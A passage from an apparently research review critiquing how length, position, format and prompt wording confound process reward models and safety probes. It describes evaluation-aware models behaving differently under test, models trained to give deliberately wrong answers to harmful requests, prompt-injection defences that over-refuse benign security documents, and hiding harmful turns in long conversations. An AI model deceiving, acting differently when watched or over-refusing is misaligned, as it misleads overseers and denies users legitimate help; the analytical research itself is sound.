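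To test the corrections, the team gave each PRM 16 solutions per problem, eight written by a language model and eight lengthened copies. The table shows the results with Llama-3-70B as the language model and a PRM that the team trained on PRM800K. GSM-Plus is a harder variant of GSM8K, and "length" is the average length of the chosen solutions.

| Corrections | MATH500 accuracy | Length | GSM-Plus accuracy | Length |
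| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.8% | 556 | 71.0% | 325 |
| Penalty | 44.8% | 495 | 71.5% | 300 |
| Estimator | 44.8% | 525 | 71.5% | 304 |
| Penalty and estimator | 48.0% | 370 | 72.1% | 259 |
| Estimator and joint training | 48.2% | 495 | 73.2% | 237 |
| All three | 49.2% | 313 | 73.8% | 203 |

All three together gained 4.4 points on MATH500, or 22 of 500 problems. On solutions from two weaker models, the gains were 0.2 and 1.0 points. The shorter solutions are less impressive than they look, because every lengthened copy had a shorter version with the same answer. A PRM could cut the average length a great deal by choosing the shorter version, without judging reasoning any better.

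The corrected PRM also gave the original and lengthened steps much more similar scores. This directly repeats the intervention test and is better evidence that the artefact shrank than the accuracy gain is. But the team used the same two ways of lengthening steps, so it remains unclear whether the correction works for other kinds of padding.

Penalising length could easily harm steps that need to be long. Suppose a correct step of 120 tokens scores 0.9 and a wrong one of 20 tokens scores 0.7. With a penalty of α = 0.001 per token, their corrected scores are 0.78 and 0.68, still in the right order. With α = 0.003, they are 0.54 and 0.64, so the wrong step scores higher. The risk is greater when the lowest step score determines the score of the whole solution, as in these experiments, because one necessarily long step can then give a correct solution a low score.

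Zheng and colleagues warn that a penalty alone may remove useful reasoning and reduce accuracy. In their results, however, accuracy with the penalty alone was unchanged on MATH500 and half a point higher on GSM-Plus. But a test set in which every long solution has a shorter equivalent is unlikely to reveal the harm, because choosing the shorter version loses nothing. A better test would use correct long steps that have no shorter equivalent and count how many the PRM rejects before and after the correction. If high-reward solutions are usually longer, as in the sparse-autoencoder data above, that count could rise sharply.

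A length correction also leaves other weaknesses unfixed. Shihab and colleagues tried using a version of it to detect edited solutions. They subtracted a small amount from the score for each step and flagged solutions whose score still rose by more than 10%. For Math-Shepherd, this caught 13% of solutions with extra steps and 22% of reordered ones, and wrongly flagged 4% to 5% of unedited solutions. Combining the PRM with a language-model judge caught 19% and 34% of these two groups, respectively, with about the same false-alarm rate.

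### Matching correct and incorrect steps

Another approach changes the training comparisons instead of the finished score. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) begin with the finding that PRMs accept too many wrong steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps in PRMBench. The researchers attribute this partly to training data, such as PRM800K, in which most steps are correct.

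Their method, PRISM, trains on pairs of steps that could follow the same prefix, one correct and one incorrect. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the correct and incorrect steps. Only the difference counts. If position adds the same amount to both scores, it cancels out, so training gives the PRM no reason to learn it. This is within-group comparison, used for training instead of testing.

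PRISM fine-tunes an existing PRM, and the same cancellation means that this training does not remove any position bias the PRM already has. Length does not cancel, because the two steps in a pair can differ in length. If the correct step is usually longer, the PRM can still learn to favour long steps.

PRM800K yielded only about 26,000 pairs. The team increased this to about 220,000 by taking later steps from the same solution and treating them as incorrect continuations of an earlier prefix. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, stating the roots before simplifying the equation counts as a wrong next step. Nearly nine in ten pairs therefore use a later step as the negative example.

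These negatives may introduce an artefact of their own. A step taken from late in a solution is often recognisable because it states a result or uses a quantity before it is defined. The PRM could learn to reject steps that sound like conclusions, including correct ones that skip ahead. The labels also change meaning, from "this step is false" to "this step does not belong here yet".

PRISM lowered the share of wrong steps accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%. Fine-tuning on the larger dataset with the ordinary loss lowered it only to 67.0%, so the paired loss seems to matter. PRISM also raised the share of correct steps rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. The average of the two error rates still fell from about 37% to 30%, which suggests that the PRM became both stricter and better at telling correct steps from wrong ones.

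The published rates imply that the benchmark has about 80,000 correct steps and only 13,000 wrong ones. Compared with the PRM it started from, PRISM caught about 2,900 more wrong steps but also rejected more than 6,000 additional correct ones, so it made more mistakes overall.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that this is a good trade for best-of-N selection. If a share p of solutions is right and a detector accepts every right solution and a share α of the wrong ones, the accuracy of its choice cannot exceed

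p / (p + (1 − p)α),

however many solutions it sees. With half of the solutions right, reducing α from 0.69 to 0.47 would raise this ceiling from 59% to 68%. Rejecting right solutions has no such ceiling, since drawing more samples will eventually produce one that the detector accepts. This assumes that the detector accepts at least some right solutions to every problem. If it rejects all long arguments, and a problem requires one, more samples will not help.

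Results beyond PRMBench are mixed. On ProcessBench, F1 rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on grade-school problems, stayed about level on MATH, and fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on olympiad problems. A small policy trained with PRISM scored higher than one trained with the other PRM on GSM8K (42.5% versus 31.2%) and two other sets, and slightly lower on two. Neither policy solved any AIME problems. PRISM did better throughout in best-of-N and guided search. These experiments show that PRISM is more useful for some purposes, but they don't show whether it relies less on step length or position, because none of them changes only one of those variables.

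### Centring the scores of wrong solutions

It is also possible to leave the PRM alone and limit what its mistakes can do during training. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called PROGRS. For each problem, the policy writes several solutions, and an answer key separates right from wrong. PROGRS then works in three steps:

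1. Compute the average PRM score of the wrong solutions to that problem.
2. Subtract this average from the score of each wrong solution, and leave the scores of right solutions unchanged.
3. Add a multiple of the resulting score to the ordinary reward for a right answer.

In the paper's example, a well-written but wrong solution to an optimisation problem had a PRM score of 0.736, and the wrong solutions to that problem averaged 0.643. Centring subtracts this average, which leaves the solution a bonus of 0.093. The average bonus across wrong solutions is then zero, so the policy cannot gain on average by writing wrong solutions fluently.

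With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 69.7% for the better of two baselines trained only on final answers. With the raw PRM score, without centring, accuracy fell to 67.8%, below both baselines. The raw score was also worse than using no PRM on OlympiadBench, but it beat both baselines on three of the other four benchmarks. Solutions were longer without centring on four of the six benchmarks, most clearly on the 2025 AIME, where the average rose from 1,157 to 1,274 tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS beat both baselines on three benchmarks and trailed the better one on the other three.

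Rezaei Ravari and colleagues say that centring makes the training signal less noisy without changing its expected value. That would be true if they subtracted the same amount from every solution, but they subtract it only from wrong ones. This lowers the reward for wrong solutions relative to right ones, which has the same effect as a larger reward for right answers. Their own results are consistent with this reading, since subtracting one average from all solutions reached 63.8% on MATH-500, while PROGRS reached 74.1% with the same number of solutions per problem. Raising the reward for right answers might therefore produce some of the gain without changing how the PRM scores are used.

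Centring does not remove an artefact from the PRM's scores, because it leaves the ranking among wrong solutions unchanged. If the PRM scores longer solutions higher, the longest wrong solution still gets a bonus and the shortest a penalty. Right solutions keep their raw scores, so longer ones are favoured there too. The artefact has the most influence on hard problems, where the solutions may all be wrong. The answer key then marks them all the same, and the policy learns only from the PRM's ranking.

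## Format, prompt wording and position in safety classifiers

Researchers also build detectors for properties that matter to safety, such as deception, harmful intent or a model's awareness that it is being tested. Most of these properties have no answer key, so researchers usually create the labels by collecting two sets of texts, or writing two prompts, that should differ in the property. The two sets or prompts often also differ in layout, wording or length.

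### Tests that look like tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would make safety evaluations unreliable, so several teams have looked for signs of recognition in models' activations. A common method is to train a probe to separate benchmark questions from users' chatbot messages. But benchmark questions often have a fixed layout, such as a question followed by four lettered options, and a probe could learn to detect that layout instead of the model's recognition of a test.

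Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by varying context and format separately. She supplemented the usual benchmark questions and chat messages with chat messages that another language model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and with opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning benchmark. The original chat messages had a median length of 113 characters, compared with 248 for the benchmark questions, so Devbunova sampled the chat messages to match the questions' lengths, which left 1,076 of each.

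The table shows how often two probes classified each kind of prompt as an evaluation. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages. The paired probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | evaluation | casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
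| Chat messages | deployment | casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten chat messages | deployment | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe averaged 99.4% accuracy on the two kinds of prompt it trained on, but only 51% across all four kinds. That is little better than the 50% it would score by ignoring context and calling every benchmark-style prompt an evaluation. Length can't explain its success on the two training kinds, because those prompts had matching lengths. Formality doesn't seem to explain it either, since the probe classified almost no chat messages as evaluations when Devbunova had them rewritten in an academic tone without changing their layout.

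The paired probe averaged 98%, and Devbunova concludes that it learned the context once format no longer revealed the label. That conclusion is doubtful because the label still matched the source. All of the deployment prompts, and none of the evaluation prompts, began as chat messages from one collection. The opening line of a dialogue also contains little to indicate a test, so a score of 100% on those lines suggests that the probe detected which dataset they came from. Devbunova describes the lines as only an approximation of a conversational evaluation.

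The rewritten chat messages are better evidence, but they also allow another interpretation. A model has to infer from clues who wrote a prompt and why, and a list of lettered options is a good clue that it is in a test. The rewriting may therefore have triggered a real expectation of being tested, which the standard probe detected. The experiment cannot distinguish that expectation from simple recognition of the layout.

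Either way, the probe would be a poor guide to whether a model recognizes safety tests, which often look like ordinary requests. Neither probe classified any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench as an evaluation, though both are collections of harmful requests used to test models.

### The wording of the contrast prompts

Another method needs no benchmark questions for training. Researchers write one prompt that announces a test and another that suggests ordinary use, then attach each to the same tasks. The difference between the average activations for the two prompts gives a direction in activation space. Researchers then measure how well new prompts separate along this direction, and some have compared that score across models to find out whether larger models are more aware of tests.

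The label here is which prompt the researcher attached, so it is correlated with the prompt's exact wording. To measure the effect of wording, Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six prompts that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs around identical tasks. Noël scored each direction by the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, measured on 400 prompts.

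In four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, whether the score appeared to rise or fall with model size depended on the prompt wording. When Noël kept the same test announcement and changed only the ordinary-use prompt, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 with one wording, −0.02 with another and −0.82 with a third. Of the 36 prompt pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one.

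Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that the score rises with model size, with a correlation of 0.60 across 15 models, but Archit Manek reported a negative correlation in 2026. Both earlier correlations fall within the range that Noël produced by changing the wording.

Correlations across four models are often large by chance. Noël's trends were at least stable, since the slope for a given pair of prompts was similar on separate halves of the test prompts. Two more model families, one with six sizes and one with four, also showed both positive and negative correlations. Most were positive in every family, though, and as many as 83% were in one, so the trend may not be entirely a product of wording. The one correction that Noël could apply to Chaudhary and colleagues' result lowered the correlation only from 0.60 to 0.56. The experiment does undermine the practice of comparing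 models with a single pair of prompts.

Noël puts a number on that weakness with a reliability coefficient, the share of variation in scores that reflects consistent differences between models:

reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(kn)).

Here M is the variance between models, W is the variance from models responding differently to different prompt pairs, I is the variance from models responding differently to different sets of test items, and R is the remaining variance. The number of prompt pairs is k, and the number of item sets is n. With one of each, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, because adding items does not reduce W/k, while unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.541. If models differ as much as published scores suggest, about nine prompt pairs would raise reliability to 0.80, a conventional standard.

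A separate problem is that the format of the test prompts differs by label. Those labelled "testing" are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and those labelled "deployment" are real user requests. A classifier that only counted how often each word appeared separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" and "would" for testing and "write" and "message" for deployment. A classifier using only length had an AUROC of 0.595.

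Noël tested how high a meaningless direction could score on such prompts by taking Manek's contrast pairs and randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as the test. The resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores for four models. Choosing the best layer raises these scores, because even a meaningless direction will separate the prompts fairly well at some layer. A score well above zero is therefore weak evidence of awareness unless it also beats this control.

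### Pairs matched in style, length and topic

One response is to write the contrast prompts more carefully. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 prompt pairs from earlier work. The prompts in each pair share a task and, according to the paper, match in style, length and topic. One contains wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Benchmark layout cannot have shaped the direction derived from these pairs as it shaped Devbunova's standard probe.

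The direction was tested on real chatbot conversations and on prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. Its AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in each of six models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters. Random directions reportedly did not explain the result.

Test prompts can still differ in surface features when the training pairs are matched. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the MASK prompts and chatbot conversations differ in topic, style and length, but argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate a direction built from matched pairs. This is a reasonable argument about how the direction arose, but it does not show why the direction separates these particular prompts. For instance, a direction that partly represents formal instructions could separate the two sets for that reason, and a comparison with random directions would not reveal it.

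The AUROC also varied by layer. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, it fell below 0.5, so the direction ranked ordinary conversations as more test-like than MASK prompts. In the largest model, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance after that.

The best evidence that the direction is related to evaluation comes from an experiment in which the team added it to the activations of four models during text generation. Another model scored the outputs from 0 to 3 for expressed awareness of a test. The average score rose by up to 1.5 points for one model and by about 0.7 and 0.2 for two others, while the fourth gave irregular results and some empty answers. Without the intervention, the direction barely predicted which outputs would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no higher than for random directions.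 There was little variation to predict, since at least 93.9% of outputs showed no awareness.

Matched pairs also don't resolve Noël's objection. Noël matched strictly by attaching every prompt to the same tasks, yet directions from different wordings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 means the same direction. Directions from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, at 0.9995. Matching removes differences between the tasks, but the researcher still has to choose how to announce a test. Repeating the experiment with several sets of matched pairs would show how much this choice matters, and rewriting the test conversations in the style of MASK would show how much style matters.

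### Prompts that teach a probe about deception

Deception probes use a similar contrast. The researcher gives a model a true statement, such as a fact about blue whales, after an instruction to act either honestly or deceptively. A probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The statement is the same in both cases, so its content can't reveal the label. But the probe could still rely on anything else the instruction changes, including whether the model is playing a role.

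In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes with different instructions, facts, layers and ways of selecting tokens, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC came from each choice. On Gemma 2 9B, the instructions explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the token selection 0.6%. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the instructions explained 71.0%.

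They next looked for better instructions, using types of deception such as bluffing, evasion and concealment. The table gives the average AUROC on ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses.

| Instructions used to train the probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default ("an honest person" or "a deceptive person") | 0.689 | – |
| One alternative, used on every dataset | 0.721 | 0.032 |
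| The best deception type for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The two gains are not directly comparable. The team chose the single alternative on held-out examples but chose the best type for each dataset after seeing the results, so some of the 0.108 gain, though not all, is luck. When each dataset was split in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, versus about 6% by chance. On synthetic responses written for each of 16 types of deception, the matching probe beat the default for 12 types. Matching a probe to the expected kind of deception probably helps, but by less than 0.108.

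Natarajan and colleagues take the importance of the instructions as a sign that the probes detect an intention to deceive. The variance figures fit that view, but they would fit an artefact equally well. If each probe had learned some peculiarity of its instructions, changing the instructions would also change the scores a great deal.

On one part of MASK, the default probe's AUROC was 0.374, meaning it tended to rate honest responses as more deceptive than lies. It also flagged harmless fiction. In another example, the model played a spokesperson with orders to protect an aircraft maker's reputation but told the truth, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The team suggests that the probe may react when a truthful answer conflicts with a role that calls for lying. A probe trained with instructions about outright lies classified this example correctly.

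### Detecting deception or the instruction to deceive

Many tests of deception probes use models that have been told to deceive. The label then correlates with both the deception and the instruction, so a probe trained on instructions could easily detect the instruction instead of the deception. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examines this problem in models that respond to harmful requests with convincing but deliberately useless answers.

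The researchers needed verifiable deception, so they used arithmetic problems rewritten around harmful subjects such as smuggling. They told each model to protect the public by giving wrong answers, and kept only problems that it could solve in a harmless version, so that a wrong answer was probably deliberate. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gave 85 right and 85 wrong answers, and the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.96. Because every problem came with the same instruction, the probe could not have separated the two groups just by detecting its presence.

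But the model may have discussed the instruction only when it decided to follow it. To remove this clue, the researchers trained a version of QwQ-32B to deceive without any instruction. They gave it about 900 correct solutions to ordinary problems and about 100 deliberately wrong solutions to harmful ones. The reasoning in the wrong solutions often cited the system prompt (the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation) as the reason to deceive. Another language model rewrote those passages so that the decision seemed to be the model's own. The researchers still trained the probe on the usual pairs of instructions.

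With no system prompt, the retrained model still answered some harmful problems honestly. The probe separated 82 deceptive answers from 39 honest ones with an AUROC of 0.97. The researchers seem to have chosen the layer that worked best on these same answers, which would inflate the AUROC, but the probe clearly worked without an explicit instruction.

The probe may still have needed an explicit plan to deceive. The rewritten reasoning in the training data contains phrases such as "strategic dishonesty", and the probe averages its scores over the reasoning as well as the answer. When the researchers trained Qwen3-32B in the same way, it often planned a false answer in its reasoning and then gave the correct one. The probe flagged these cases too. The paper counts them as failures, which is right if the probe is meant to detect deceptive answers, but not if it is meant to detect whether the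 model considered deceiving.

A comparison with a text monitor supports the same conclusion. When GPT-5 read the original QwQ-32B's reasoning and answers, its verdicts matched the probe's on every problem. For this model, the probe may therefore add little to what the text already reveals. A harder test would use deceptive answers whose reasoning never mentions deception.

### Harmful requests and trigger words

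Detectors of malicious requests often learn from one list of harmful instructions and another of harmless ones. Noël examined one such pair, which researchers have used to study why models refuse requests. Word frequencies separated the lists with an AUROC of 0.993, and length alone reached 0.799. A probe that scores 0.99 on them could be detecting harmful intent, alarming vocabulary or both.

Vocabulary is partly a legitimate signal for safety classifiers, because requests for help with a crime tend to name the crime. But harmless texts can use the same words. A detector that relies on vocabulary will flag a nurse asking about lethal doses, and a test set without such questions will not reveal the problem.

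Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, report this kind of failure in defences against prompt injection, where text an agent reads, such as a web page, contains instructions meant to take control of the agent. The defences they studied fine-tune the agent's own model on examples with and without attacks. If certain words appear mainly in the attacks, the model can learn to react to those words instead of identifying who is giving the instructions.

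To test this, they collected 61 harmless technical documents that use security terms, such as instructions for bypassing a certificate check during software development. Without a defence, Llama-3-8B refused none of them. It refused 70.5% after training with the StruQ defence and 24.6% after training with SecAlign. For Mistral-7B, the rates with these defences were 54.5% and 36.1%. The documents appear to have been chosen to expose such refusals, so the rates don't show how often refusals happen in ordinary work. Rewriting each document without the security terms would show more directly whether those words caused the refusals.

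The defences also affected harmless agent tasks. Li and Zhao ran 97 such tasks, added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool results, and stopped each run after ten steps.

| Model | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| with StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| with SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.9% | 50.5% |
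| with StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| with SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

With StruQ or SecAlign, between 46% and 77% of first actions failed, compared with 2% to 3% for the undefended models. At that point the agent had read only its instructions and the task, so the added phrases cannot have caused these failures. The SecAlign failures were refusals to use tools, while most StruQ failures were malformed commands, which look more like a lost skill than a reaction to trigger words.

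Li and Zhao argue that early failures lead to repeated retries until time runs out. This explanation fits Mistral-7B with SecAlign, which completed one task in a hundred, but not Llama-3-8B with StruQ, which usually failed at the first step and still completed 80.4% of tasks. Meta SecAlign, which gives untrusted text a separate role in the conversation, hardly reduced performance, so training a defence does not necessarily cause this damage.

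Position can also act as a trigger. Li and Zhao cite earlier work that found defended models treat text differently depending on its position, but they did not test position separately. If every training example puts the attack at the end of a document, a harmless tool result could set off the defence, because the latest result is also near the end of what an agent has read. Placing harmless text and attacks equally often at the beginning, middle and end would remove the correlation between position and attacks.

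### Turn number in long conversations

Some safety classifiers give one score to a whole conversation. A conversation usually counts as harmful if any message in it is harmful, and a longer conversation has more chances to contain a harmful message, so its length is a clue to whether it counts as harmful.

Suppose each turn has a 2% chance of being harmful, regardless of its position in the conversation, and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns. The classifier flags a conversation if it flags any turn.

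| | 5 turns | 20 turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations with a harmful turn | 9.6% | 33.2% |
| Entirely harmless conversations flagged | 4.9% | 18.2% |

If half of the conversations have 5 turns and half have 20, ranking them by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.68. As in a reasoning trace, length is a fair clue to whether something has gone wrong so far, but not to whether the latest message is harmful. A score for the whole conversation mixes these two questions. People who write long, harmless conversations also face nearly four times as many false alarms as those who write short ones.

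Averaging the turns' scores causes the opposite problem. If one harmful turn scores 0.9 and every harmless turn scores 0.1, the average is 0.26 in a conversation of 5 turns and 0.14 in one of 20. A user could hide a harmful request among harmless messages.

Copying each conversation's label to all its turns creates the same association in training data. In this example, 21% of the first five turns would be labeled "harmful", compared with 33% of turns 6 to 20. If the service ended conversations at the first harmful message, the pattern would reverse slightly, to about 18% and 15%. However, the harmful message would then always come last.

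In real conversations, the chance of harm may also rise from turn to turn. Some users start with innocent questions and gradually move towards a request that the model would have refused at the start, and others rephrase a request after each refusal. Earlier turns are therefore evidence of whether the latest one is harmful. "How much would I need?" may be harmful after a question about poison, though it is harmless after one about flour. Regressing out turn number would remove some of this evidence along with the spurious effect of position.

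With labels on individual turns, researchers can run a fairer test by comparing harmful and harmless messages at the same turn number. They can also score one harmful message and one harmless message after two turns of unrelated small talk, then score the same two messages after twenty. If both scores rise by the same amount, the classifier is responding to the length of the conversation.
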